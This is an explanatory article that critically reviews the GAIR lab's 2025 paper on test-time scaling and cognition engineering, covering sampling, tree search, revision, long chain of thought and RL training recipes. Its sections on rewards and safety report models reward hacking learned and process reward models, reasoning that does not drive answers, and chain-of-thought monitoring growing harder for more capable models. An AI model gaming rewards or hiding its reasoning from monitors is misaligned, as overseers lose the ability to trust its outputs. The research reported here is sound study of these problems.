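# "Generative AI Act II": the GAIR lab's 2025 paper on test-time scaling and cognition engineering

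## The paper and its argument for a second act

*Generative AI Act II* (2025), by Xia, Qin and colleagues, is a paper on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its fourteen authors all belong to the Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They include the first author, Shijie Xia, who was then a first-year doctoral student, and the corresponding author, Pengfei Liu, who was Xia's adviser. They argue that generative AI entered a second period in 2024, when developers began getting better answers by letting a model use more computation on each question. They call the deliberate building of this ability *cognition engineering*.

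"Generative AI Act II" describes itself in section 11 as both a survey and a position paper, and readers have to judge the two differently. They can check the survey against the large literature it sorts (the lab's companion list has more than 300 papers). The position rests on a definition, a division of recent history and a hypothesis about how knowledge is represented in a model.

The first version is dated 18 April 2025. Three days later, the lab announced it with code, data and a reading list on the repository page for GAIR-NLP's *Generative AI Act II* (2025). A third version followed on 29 April. The title varies. Xia's undated CV lists a paper by the same fourteen people as *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, while the lab's project page uses the original title.

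### Pretraining, reasoning and test-time scaling

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first and largest, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. Meta pretrained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The model stores what it learns in its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. In later stages, together called post-training, developers may train the model to imitate example responses. They may also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever tended to earn a reward.

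A *chain of thought* is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as the foundation of every test-time scaling method, but one with a weakness. A single chain has no way to recover from an early mistake, which spoils the steps after it.

*Test-time scaling* means improving a model's answers by using more computation when it answers, without changing its weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines this formally, with c as the computing budget for one answer and c₀ as the ordinary budget. The budget might count samples, reasoning steps, search depth, rounds of verification or tool calls. Test-time scaling uses the computation that c adds beyond c₀.

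Pretraining a larger base model costs a great deal up front but improves every future answer. Extra computation at answering time improves only the answer being produced, but an operator can choose how much to use for each query. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of quick replies to easy questions and longer deliberation on hard or valuable ones.

### Two acts and three limits

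Xia and colleagues date Act I from 2020 to 2023 and credit it with organising a great deal of human knowledge and making it available to anyone who can type a question. During this period, developers made models larger and trained them on more text, and users steered them through *prompt engineering*, which means wording a request to get the desired output.

"Generative AI Act II" also identifies three limits in the models of the first act. The first is *knowledge latency*. A model mostly learns what its training text repeats often, so it learns recent ideas late and incompletely. The second is *shallow reasoning*, which means the models can make simple inferences but fail on problems with many dependent steps. The third is *limited thought processes*, a lack of human-like depth on new or open-ended questions.

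"Generative AI Act II" dates the second act from 2024 onward. It argues that test-time scaling turns models from "knowledge-retrieval systems" into "thought-construction engines" and creates a "mind-level connection" between people and AI.

Test-time scaling cannot address all three limits. The weights stay frozen while a model answers, so a fact missing from them stays unavailable however long the model reasons, unless a search engine or some other tool provides it. Knowledge latency is therefore as much a problem for Act II as for Act I. The case for a second act rests on the other two limits, which overlap heavily because a model that goes wrong after a few steps of inference will also look shallow on an open-ended question.

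### What cognition engineering means

Xia and colleagues base their definition on the data-information-knowledge-wisdom pyramid, an old scheme from information science. *Data* are raw facts without meaning of their own. *Information* is data with order and context. *Knowledge* is a grasp of rules, patterns and relationships that one can apply. *Wisdom*, at the top, is deep comprehension, including judgement, creativity and metacognition, the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. They place traditional AI systems on the two lowest levels and Act I language models on the knowledge level.

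"Generative AI Act II" defines cognition engineering as a "systematic methodology that constructs and optimizes" the ability of AI systems to move from knowledge to wisdom. The methodology uses "specific design patterns, training strategies, and computational allocations". The authors use *cognition* to mean more than the mental processing that psychologists usually mean by it, and reserve the word for the wisdom level, which is knowing why and how as well as what. *Engineering* means that people deliberately design the training and the use of computation to produce this result.

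Prompt engineering changes only the request, to draw out knowledge the model already has. Cognition engineering involves designing a strategy for searching that knowledge more deeply, and may include retraining the model to search better. It also differs from scaling up pretraining. "Generative AI Act II" describes it as redirecting computation from knowledge-focused pretraining towards thinking, using records of how people reason and strategies that a model discovers for itself through reinforcement learning.

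The distinction between prompt engineering and test-time scaling is less clear than this suggests. Chain of thought entered the literature as a prompting technique in 2022, in the middle of Act I, and Xia and colleagues list it among the breakthroughs behind test-time scaling. A user who asked a model to work step by step in 2022 was doing both prompt engineering and test-time scaling.

The larger problem is "wisdom". "Generative AI Act II" describes it through traits such as judgement and creativity but gives no measure of it, so no result could show whether a system had reached the top of the pyramid. In section 10 the paper concedes that researchers mostly gauge cognitive behaviour by counting words such as "wait". Such counts are hard to interpret, because a model can write "wait" and then repeat its error, or correct itself without any such word. Researchers can, however, measure accuracy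 well on problems that take many steps. If the definition claimed only that accuracy, it would be less ambitious but would lose no testable claim.

### The argument, premise by premise

"Generative AI Act II" starts from the claim that knowledge alone does not yield deep reasoning. It cites studies in which models with wide knowledge failed at multi-step problems, and compares them with people, who also need more than facts to become intelligent. The paper reported in 2025 that even the most advanced models struggled to produce reliable mathematical proofs. It concludes that more pretraining data alone cannot teach models to break a problem into parts or explore several routes to a solution.

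That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Tests show that existing models failed, but they don't establish whether a better pretrained model would also fail. The positive half of the premise has much stronger support. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) opens by stating flatly that language models can solve substantially harder reasoning problems with more computation at answering time. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* collects studies in which smaller models can sometimes beat much larger ones when both use the same amount of computation to answer.

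Why did the change come when it did? Xia and colleagues answer that three foundations matured together:

- **Curated knowledge.** Pretraining data grew from scraped web text into selected collections of scientific literature, textbooks, problem sets and program code. Without this store, longer thinking would have no raw material.
- **Test-time scaling.** Chains of thought, searches over several lines of reasoning, and self-correction gave models what the authors call a "cognitive workspace", much as scratch paper serves a person doing a long calculation.
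- **Self-training.** Expert reasoning is scarce, and a model that only imitates it will hardly surpass it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids both problems: the model tries a problem, a rule checks the result, and a correct result earns the reward.

The dates fit this account only in part. Among the methods the paper surveys, trained verifiers (models that score candidate answers) go back to 2021, chain-of-thought prompting to 2022 and tree search with language models to 2023. The lab's timeline of test-time scaling starts in 2020, so most of the second foundation was in place before Act I ended. Large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems is newer. OpenAI's o1 made long reasoning widely known in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed in January 2025. If something did begin in 2024, self-training explains the date better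 than test-time scaling does.

The last and boldest premise of "Generative AI Act II" is that only test-time scaling lets a model connect pieces of knowledge that lie far apart. The paper illustrates this with a picture.

### The knowledge islands hypothesis

The picture shows a map of physics concepts at three stages. After pretraining, the concepts form clusters, called "knowledge islands", with a few weak links inside and between them. Post-training adds links, mostly between close neighbours. When answering a question, the model starts at one concept and reasons step by step to a concept on another island. In the paper's example, such a path joins universal gravitation to orbital motion or to falling objects.

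Xia and colleagues introduce the picture as a hypothesis and report no experiment that tests it, but their wording becomes more certain. A few lines after calling it a hypothesis, they write that "we observe" the islands forming during pretraining, and they end the passage by describing how scaling "directly shapes" knowledge.

The physics example is also an awkward choice. Newton explained orbits and falling bodies by the same law, and many textbooks repeat the explanation, so a model trained on them has been given the link explicitly. A proper test would use pairs of facts that a model can state separately but that never occur together in its training text. Researchers could then ask questions that require both facts, once with an immediate answer and once with reasoning first. If the hypothesis is right, the immediate answers should be wrong far more often, and the gap should widen with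 the number of hops.

The word "only" is also a problem. "Generative AI Act II" claims that post-training links near neighbours, while test-time scaling links distant ones. Yet reinforcement learning *is* post-training, and in its third foundation the paper credits it with teaching models to reflect, backtrack and decide how long to reason. A model that crosses between islands today does so with habits it acquired in training. The paper leaves some room for this by specifying "conventional" post-training, but that turns a claim about three stages into a claim about which kind of post-training a model has had.

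### Construction or emergence

Reinforcement learning also makes the word "engineering" problematic. In the first version of their paper, Xia and colleagues listed "from emergence to construction" among the differences between cognition engineering and earlier ways of developing language models. They meant that people would build abilities in Act II, whereas abilities in Act I had appeared unplanned as models grew.

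DeepSeek-R1, the most prominent example of the new period, fits this contrast badly because its self-checking was emergent in the ordinary sense of the word. Its developers rewarded correct answers and a set format, with the reasoning inside marked tags, but did not write a routine for self-checking. The model began to re-examine its own steps because attempts that did so earned more reward.

A defender could reply that DeepSeek's engineers chose the base model, the problems and the reward, and that choosing conditions so that a wanted behaviour appears is a respectable form of engineering. This reply loses the contrast that the first version drew, because plant breeders work the same way and do not claim to have constructed the plant.

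A later version omits "from emergence to construction" from the list, but the introduction to the version of 29 April 2025 still describes engineering as "a constructive approach rather than a purely emergent one". The method section of the same version is worded more carefully, contrasting deliberate intervention with "relying exclusively on scaling approaches". DeepSeek-R1 counts against the introduction's wording but is compatible with the method section's.

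### Did pretraining have its act?

By dividing history into acts, "Generative AI Act II" suggests that the era of pretraining has ended, and other researchers shared this view. In slides for *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, Lyu and Zhang date "The Age of Pretraining" from 2020 to 2024 and state that pretraining scaling has gradually slowed.

Pretraining progress had sped up by late 2026. In "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. The evaluation group METR used those data in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" (November 2026) to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. These figures cover only one company and one kind of text,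 but they are hard to reconcile with a history that confines pretraining to a finished period.

Xia and colleagues keep a place for pretraining in Act II. Curated pretraining data is their first foundation, and the opening figure of their first version shows Act II models going through pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning (the imitation of example responses), then reinforcement learning. But their suggestion that effort would shift away from pretraining now looks dated, because developers have reason to plan the compute for pretraining and test-time scaling together. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) does this for repeated sampling, where a model answers the same question many times. Once the compute for all those samples is included, it is better to *overtrain* a model, meaning to pretrain it on more text than would be best for its size if pretraining were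 the only use of compute. Test-time scaling therefore changes how models should be pretrained, and it makes more sense to treat the two as parts of one compute budget than as successive eras.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does find, however, that progress sped up around 2024, at about the time reasoning models arrived. Its analysts warn that within the same few months developers scaled computation at answering time, used reinforcement learning more heavily and released models that write out their reasoning, so the data cannot show which of these caused the acceleration. An index built on WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks of that sort. If so, the training matters at least as much as the longer thinking,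 which again favours the paper's third foundation over its second.

### The promise of new knowledge

"Generative AI Act II" argues that Act I models struggle to produce "truly original insights or discoveries" and expects cognition engineering to change that. Models would generate many candidate explanations at once and connect findings from fields that rarely interact.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning" (May 2026). The result is new knowledge, so Xia and colleagues were right in their broad prediction, although little more than a year earlier they had described reliable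 proofs as a weakness of the best models.

It is harder to determine how much test-time scaling contributed to the disproof. The result came from one model with one training history, so it doesn't separate the effect of long reasoning from the effects of better pretraining or more reinforcement learning. To separate them, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with much less reasoning allowed, and then run a weaker base model with the full amount.

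The promise is also most plausible in mathematics. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) distinguishes *internal* scaling, which uses only the information in the weights and the prompt, from *external* scaling, in which an instrument outside the model, such as a test runner or a search index, examines the model's work and returns an observation. Lengthening a chain of thought and drawing more samples are both internal. A theorem is a consequence of axioms, so internal scaling can in principle reach one that nobody has proved before, but the side effects of an untried drug do not follow from anything in the weights. Connecting existing knowledge may therefore take a model a long way in mathematics, while the experimental sciences still require experiments.

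### Other ways to divide the period

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital had already used similar theatrical wording in "Generative AI's Act Two" (2023) and "Generative AI's Act o1" (2024). Two essays from the same spring as the GAIR paper also announced a new period, but each put the break from the previous period somewhere else.

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in "The Second Half" (April 2025) that the recipe for solving tasks already worked: pretrain a language model at scale, let it reason, and apply reinforcement learning. He expected the scarce skill to be choosing problems worth solving and designing evaluations that reflect real usefulness. Xia and colleagues think the remaining work is building the ability to think, which Yao considered largely under control. Their trouble with measuring "wisdom" is a fair example of the evaluation problem Yao described.

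David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, divided AI's development differently in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They expected learning from human data to give way to agents learning from their own interaction with their environment, over long periods and with rewards that come from that environment. GAIR's third foundation is similar, since a model that learns from its own attempts is learning from a narrow kind of experience. But Silver and Sutton thought agents might outgrow humanlike reasoning, while Xia and colleagues treat records of human thinking as one of the main materials for the second act.

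## Four ways to spend more computation on an answer

Xia and colleagues describe every kind of test-time scaling with one formula, y ~ M(· | q, g, φ). A *generator* g, normally a language model, receives a query q, and a search strategy M guides it towards the best response y. The symbol φ stands for everything else the strategy needs, which may include a verifier to score candidate answers. It also includes a setting, such as the number of samples, that the operator can raise to use more computation. A method's *scaling law* relates that setting to performance.

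Almost any procedure that produces an answer fits this formula, so the formula alone predicts nothing. It is still useful for comparing different methods, because each has a quantity that can be increased and a point beyond which increasing it stops helping.

### Parallel sampling

In parallel sampling, the generator answers the same question N times independently, and a selection rule picks one answer. Raising N uses more computation. *Majority voting* picks the most frequent answer. *Best-of-N* picks the response with the highest verifier score. *Score-weighted voting* adds up the verifier scores for each distinct answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

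These rules can disagree completely. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem six times:

| Answer | Verifier scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks 12, best-of-N picks 18 and score-weighted voting picks 15. The table doesn't show which is right. Best-of-N relies on a single score, so one overrated response can make it pick a wrong answer. Majority voting doesn't use the verifier's scores, and it fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. Score-weighted voting uses both votes and scores, but its margin here is small. It would have picked 12 if the verifier's score for one of the 15s had been 0.15 lower.

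Researchers often report *Pass@N*, the probability that at least one of N answers is correct, which makes results look better. If each independent try has a 20% chance of being correct, all ten tries fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so ten tries include a correct answer about 89% of the time. But the user wants one answer, and on average only two of the ten are right. Majority voting will pick the right answer if the wrong ones differ from one another. If the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

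A verifier's mistakes can also limit how accurate the accepted answers are. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also 10% of wrong ones. From 100 tries at a 20% success rate, it accepts 20 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 71% of the time. Taking more samples doesn't raise that figure, and at a 5% success rate it falls to 34%. Stroebl and colleagues (2024), whom Xia and colleagues cite, observed this problem in programming, where code can pass the available tests and still be wrong.

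Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how often models generate a correct answer but fail to submit it. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems, then judged their own programs to choose one. Of the 500 sets of programs, 457 contained a correct one, but the models submitted a correct one in only 376 cases, often because the judging stage returned no choice. Picking the program that passed the most public examples raised the count to 453 and took less computation. In mathematics, which has no such examples, judging did only slightly better than a vote among three answers.

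Even perfect selection can't help if no sample is correct. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand tries needs about 700 samples for a 50% chance of at least one correct answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the resulting plateau, where each further solution after the easy problems often takes exponentially more computation.

### Tree search

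Tree search scores partial solutions, so it can drop a bad one without generating the rest of the answer. The generator proposes several continuations of a partial solution, a *value function* estimates how promising each one is, and a search algorithm selects which to extend. A continuation is usually one reasoning step, but it can also be a single token, which suits code because one wrong character may break a program.

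*Beam search* keeps the best few partial solutions at every level. *Depth-first search* follows one path until it looks hopeless and then backs up. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which the Go program AlphaGo used, selects a promising but little-explored point, adds a continuation, evaluates it, and uses the result to update its estimates for every step on the path.

Estimating a step's value well takes a lot of computation. One way is to let the model finish the solution many times from that step and count how often it reaches the right answer. With five candidate steps and ten completions each, choosing a single step requires fifty completions. Developers can instead train a *process reward model*, which scores steps directly, but its errors then affect which steps the search chooses.

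An operator can widen the tree, deepen it or run more trial completions. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that the gains eventually level off, and Xia and colleagues suggest this is because the generator runs out of different continuations to propose. The best algorithm varies by task. In studies that "Generative AI Act II" cites, Monte Carlo tree search beat beam search on code in the same computing time, while A* was faster than Monte Carlo tree search at calling software interfaces.

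### Multi-turn correction

In multi-turn correction, a model drafts an answer, receives feedback and rewrites the draft. The operator can add more rounds. The feedback may come from the same model or from an outside source, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker.

Whether repeated revision works depends largely on whether the model gets outside feedback. An error message from an interpreter gives the model new information, and performance then rises with further rounds until it levels off. Xia and colleagues report that without outside feedback, ordinary models generally criticise their own reasoning unreliably, and extra rounds can lower accuracy. Training a model to correct itself helps. Snell and colleagues found that a model trained this way kept improving for more rounds than the training had used.

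Yang and colleagues give a formula for how revision changes accuracy. Let p be the accuracy of the first drafts, r the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and d the share of right drafts that it spoils. The change is (1 − p)r − pd. If revision repairs 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 10% of right ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains six percentage points, but one that starts at 90% loses six. The more accurate the first drafts are, the smaller d must be relative to r to keep revision from lowering accuracy.

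In their tests, revision raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score on 60 mathematics problems from 46 correct answers to 48 and lowered Qwen3-Next's from 31 to 30. On 160 tasks in simulated apps, where actions can't be undone, a self-review every two turns reduced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 78 to 55.

### Long chain of thought

A long chain of thought carries out the search within a single response. The model may reconsider a step, return to an earlier one, check a result or switch to another approach, without an outside program controlling when it does so. Spending more computation means generating more tokens. The developers of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both reported log-linear gains, with each doubling of the token count adding roughly the same amount of accuracy.

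Yet several studies found that shorter responses are correct more often than longer ones. This is partly because models write more on harder problems, where they also fail more. Length itself may also lower accuracy, if the reasoning in longer responses is more convoluted. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary the length of responses to the same question. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) did this with *budget forcing*, in which software suppresses the marker that ends the model's reasoning or inserts it early, and found that accuracy rose with length.

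The clearest waste is *overthinking*. A model may use hundreds of tokens on 2 + 3 because it reaches 5 early but keeps reasoning. Developers can ask for brevity in the prompt, send easy questions to a cheaper model or penalise length during training. Prompting works only on simple tasks, and models don't strictly follow token limits set in a prompt.

### Performance per unit of computation

To compare methods, Xia and colleagues define efficiency as f(C, M)/C, where f is the performance of method M with computing budget C. Suppose a method scores 50% with one unit of computation and 80% with ten. Its efficiency falls from 50 to 8, although many users would accept the extra computation for the better result. Because returns diminish, the ratio usually favors the smallest budget. It ranks methods sensibly only when their budgets are equal, and then the ranking is the same as ranking by score.

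*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that comparing strategies at a fixed compute budget shows which one works better at that budget, but not how much continuing with it would help. An operator who has already used ten units of computation needs to know how much an eleventh would improve the answer.

### The case for long chain of thought

Xia and colleagues compare the standard version of each method, before any refinements:

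| Method | Parts needed | Control over computation | Adapts to difficulty | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | Generator, usually a scorer | Coarse | No | No |
| Tree search | Generator, value function | Coarse | Partly | No |
| Multi-turn correction | Generator, feedback source, reviser | Coarse | Partly | No |
| Long chain of thought | One specially trained model | None | Yes | Yes |

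"Generative AI Act II" says that the four methods are hard to rank absolutely by performance, because implementations vary and fair comparisons are difficult. It still concludes that long chain of thought is the best overall, because it is simpler and more adaptive, has a higher performance ceiling and shows a wider range of cognitive behaviours. The drawbacks it lists are that the method needs extra training and that the length of the chain is hard to control. Cutting a chain off at a fixed number of tokens may leave no usable answer.

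The evidence for long reasoning's higher ceiling compares o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which had special training, with other methods running on ordinary models, so some of the gap may come from the training. The simplicity of long reasoning also depends partly on whether training is counted. A long-reasoning model needs no separate verifier when it answers, but its developers needed a source of reward to train it.

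A fairer test would hold the trained model fixed and vary how it uses its tokens. Setlur and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites in its discussion of combined methods, did this by comparing budget forcing, which lengthens one chain, with sampling several shorter answers. Sampling shorter answers worked better for the same amount of computation, likely because a new sample can avoid an early mistake that a longer chain might keep building on.

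The best method also depends on the question. Snell and colleagues found that beam search works better on hard questions with a small compute budget, and best-of-N works better on easier questions with a large one. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend combining the methods, and this advice is better supported than their choice of a best method overall.

### Whether small models are a bargain

With a fixed amount of computation, an operator can sample a large model a few times or a small model many times. Xia and colleagues cite mixed results on which is better. Brown and colleagues (2024) found larger models better for code and smaller ones better for mathematics. Wu and colleagues (2024) also favoured small models for mathematics, but found that their performance levels off sooner. These studies measured computation mainly by counting arithmetic operations.

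*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for reading from memory. To write each new token, a model reads stored data about all the earlier ones, called the *KV cache*, so the total amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Small models reduce this reading less than their size suggests. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 gigabytes. Qwen3-32B has more than fifty times as many parameters, but its cache for the same length takes up only 8 gigabytes.

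Small models look overrated when memory is counted as well as computation. In the Qwen3 family, it was more efficient to increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before using longer reasoning chains or more samples. For distilled DeepSeek models, which were trained on a stronger model's outputs, the threshold was about 7 billion. Choosing models this way cut the resources needed for the same accuracy by up to a factor of three.

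The thresholds depend on the hardware and on serving many users at once, which lets them share each read of the model's weights. *Sparse attention*, in which a model consults only part of its cache, also reduces the resources needed for long answers. The best-of-N results assume perfect selection, so they are Pass@N results. That assumption probably makes small models look better than they are, because they need more samples and produce more wrong answers that a verifier could accept by mistake, so the case against them may be stronger in practice.

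### What the 2026 comparisons change

By 2026, long chain of thought had become the starting point for such comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested five inexpensive models that already reason before answering, to see what parallel sampling or revision adds. They counted every call toward the budget, including those that judge or criticise an answer.

Generating two samples and using public examples to select one raised programming accuracy by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Generating three samples and having a judge choose one raised mathematics accuracy by 4.0 points but lowered programming accuracy by 8.6, mostly because judging stages failed. With a fallback that submitted the first available program when the judge made no choice, programming accuracy instead rose by 3.6 points. None of the methods raised average accuracy on tasks where models act in a software environment.

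A better model was sometimes better value than more computation on a weaker one. Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems at about 10 cents each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with three samples and a judge, solved 52 at about 18 cents each, or 9 cents at off-peak prices.

The paper's ranking therefore holds only in part. Long reasoning is a justified default, but making the chain longer is not reliably the best use of additional computation. Yang and colleagues did not test tree search, so their results don't show where it ranks. Performance also need not rise steadily with the budget, a caution from Hariri and colleagues that applies to all four methods.

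### More reasoning and safer behaviour

In section 6.6, Xia and colleagues argue that having a model reason and interact more while answering is a scalable way to make its behaviour safer, and one that "doesn't require retraining". They also warn that such systems may "explore decisions that exceed human cognitive limits" and pursue strategies that conflict with human values, possibly with catastrophic results.

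Some of their evidence fits the claim about retraining. SelfCheckGPT, for example, samples several responses and treats contradictions between them as a sign of invented facts. But one of their main examples, Deliberative Alignment, is a training method. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes taking a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and showing it written safety rules alongside its prompts. The developers collected its reasoning and answers, then fine-tuned the model on them with the rules removed from the prompts, so that it learned to recall the rules unaided. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the rules.

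OpenAI reported that o1, trained this way, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing malicious requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. In one example, o1 decoded a request that a user had disguised with a simple cipher, recognised the trick and refused. The models differed in their training as well as in how long they reasoned, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from reasoning longer before answering.

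Later findings on safety are mixed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews 2025 studies in which long chains of thought did not necessarily make models safer, and in which distilled reasoning models refused fewer harmful requests than the models they came from. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) applied a version of OpenAI's method to small models, using stronger models as teachers, and found that unsafe behaviour from before the training persisted. Drawing eight responses and keeping the one least similar to the original model's behaviour cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. This supports parallel sampling as a safety measure, though scores on two tests of general ability fell by about 8% and 11%.

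Whether longer thinking makes responses safer may depend on how well the request hides its harm. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that whether a model refuses or complies is mostly settled early in its reasoning and tends not to change later. By contrast, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose a model had to infer from a long text. More reasoning made responses safer at every length tested, but the gains diminished and it took more computation.

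Slow responses can be dangerous when a model controls something in motion. *RT-Safe* (2026) tested eight models at three levels of reasoning on 36 difficult navigation tasks in an environment that kept changing while they reasoned. Some models made more progress with each decision when they reasoned longer, but longer reasoning did not reliably make them safer overall, because slower responses left more time for collisions.

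The warning about strategies beyond human understanding makes it important for people to be able to follow a model's reasoning. Xia and colleagues expect written thoughts to provide a "mind-level connection" with AI. The results in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, weaken that expectation because they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

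## Training a model to reason at length

Long chain of thought is the only one of the four methods that requires special training. Xia and colleagues describe reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions as the two main ways to provide it. The worked solutions usually come from another model that already reasons at length.

### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires questions whose answers a program can check. Training repeats a cycle:

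1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known result or running code against tests, and assigns a reward.
3. The training algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage*, meaning how much better or worse it did than expected.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

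Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the *value model*, to predict the eventual reward from each partial answer. This adds a lot of computation, because developers have to run and train two large networks together.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) needs no value model. It compares each answer with the others sampled for the same question. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

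Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and each right answer earns +1 and each wrong one −1. If two are right, the mean is −0.5. The squared deviations add up to 6, so the sample standard deviation is √(6/7), or about 0.93. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.5/0.93, or about +1.62, and each wrong one gets about −0.54. Other splits give different values:

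| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on training. When all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, replaces such questions with newly sampled ones.

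When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage, so it can't distinguish the steps that helped solve the problem from those that went wrong.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls GRPO the dominant algorithm for this kind of training, but the choice of algorithm seems to matter little. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. Accuracy on new mathematics problems rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, depending on the algorithm.

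### Rewards that a model can exploit

Xia and colleagues favour rule-based rewards over learned ones for this training. A learned reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, so it can score almost any kind of response. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, including responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes (*reward hacking*). In work they cite, the learned score kept rising while the quality it was meant to measure levelled off and then fell. Larger or regularly retrained reward models reduce the problem but don't remove it. A rule that compares a number with the correct answer is much harder to exploit.

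"Generative AI Act II" also argues for *outcome rewards*, which judge only the final answer, over *process rewards*, which score each step. Process rewards have improved reinforcement learning in some studies, but labelling steps takes a lot of work, and the gains are smaller than those from using the same kind of scorer to pick the best of several finished answers. Models can also exploit process rewards. In one study, they earned high scores by repeating correct but unnecessary steps.

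These objections apply mainly to process rewards from a learned model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) used synthetic arithmetic problems, for which a program could check every step against a known solution. In that setting, process rewards reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy. Whether rewards come from rules or from a learned model may therefore matter more than whether they judge each step or only the final answer.

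Outcome rewards are the same whether a model reaches the correct answer through sound reasoning or a lucky guess. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that training with them does not generally increase the written reasoning's influence on the answer. On some tasks, the model's answer was effectively fixed before the reasoning began.

Rule-based rewards also limit training to tasks with checkable results. For research and creative writing, Xia and colleagues suggest comparing outputs with good examples or scoring them against specific criteria. Both methods usually require a judge, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

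### DeepSeek-R1 and the training recipes

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. The model learned to reason at length, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of selected long chains of thought, a step called a *cold start*. They then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning, and added a reward for keeping to one language.

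Xia and colleagues compiled a table of training recipes that lists the cold start as one remedy. Four other remedies in the table illustrate problems that can arise during training.

A model may lose variety during training by settling too early on a few ways of answering. PPO and GRPO contribute to this through *clipping*, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. DAPO raises the upper limit without changing the lower one, so the probability of unusual tokens can rise more in each round.

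Training sets a maximum answer length, and an answer that exceeds it may earn a penalty even if its reasoning was sound. DAPO *masks* these truncated answers, leaving them out of the update.

Allowing very long answers from the start of training can waste a lot of computation. The developers of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview began with a limit of 8K tokens, raised it to 16K once responses began to lengthen, and later to 24K.

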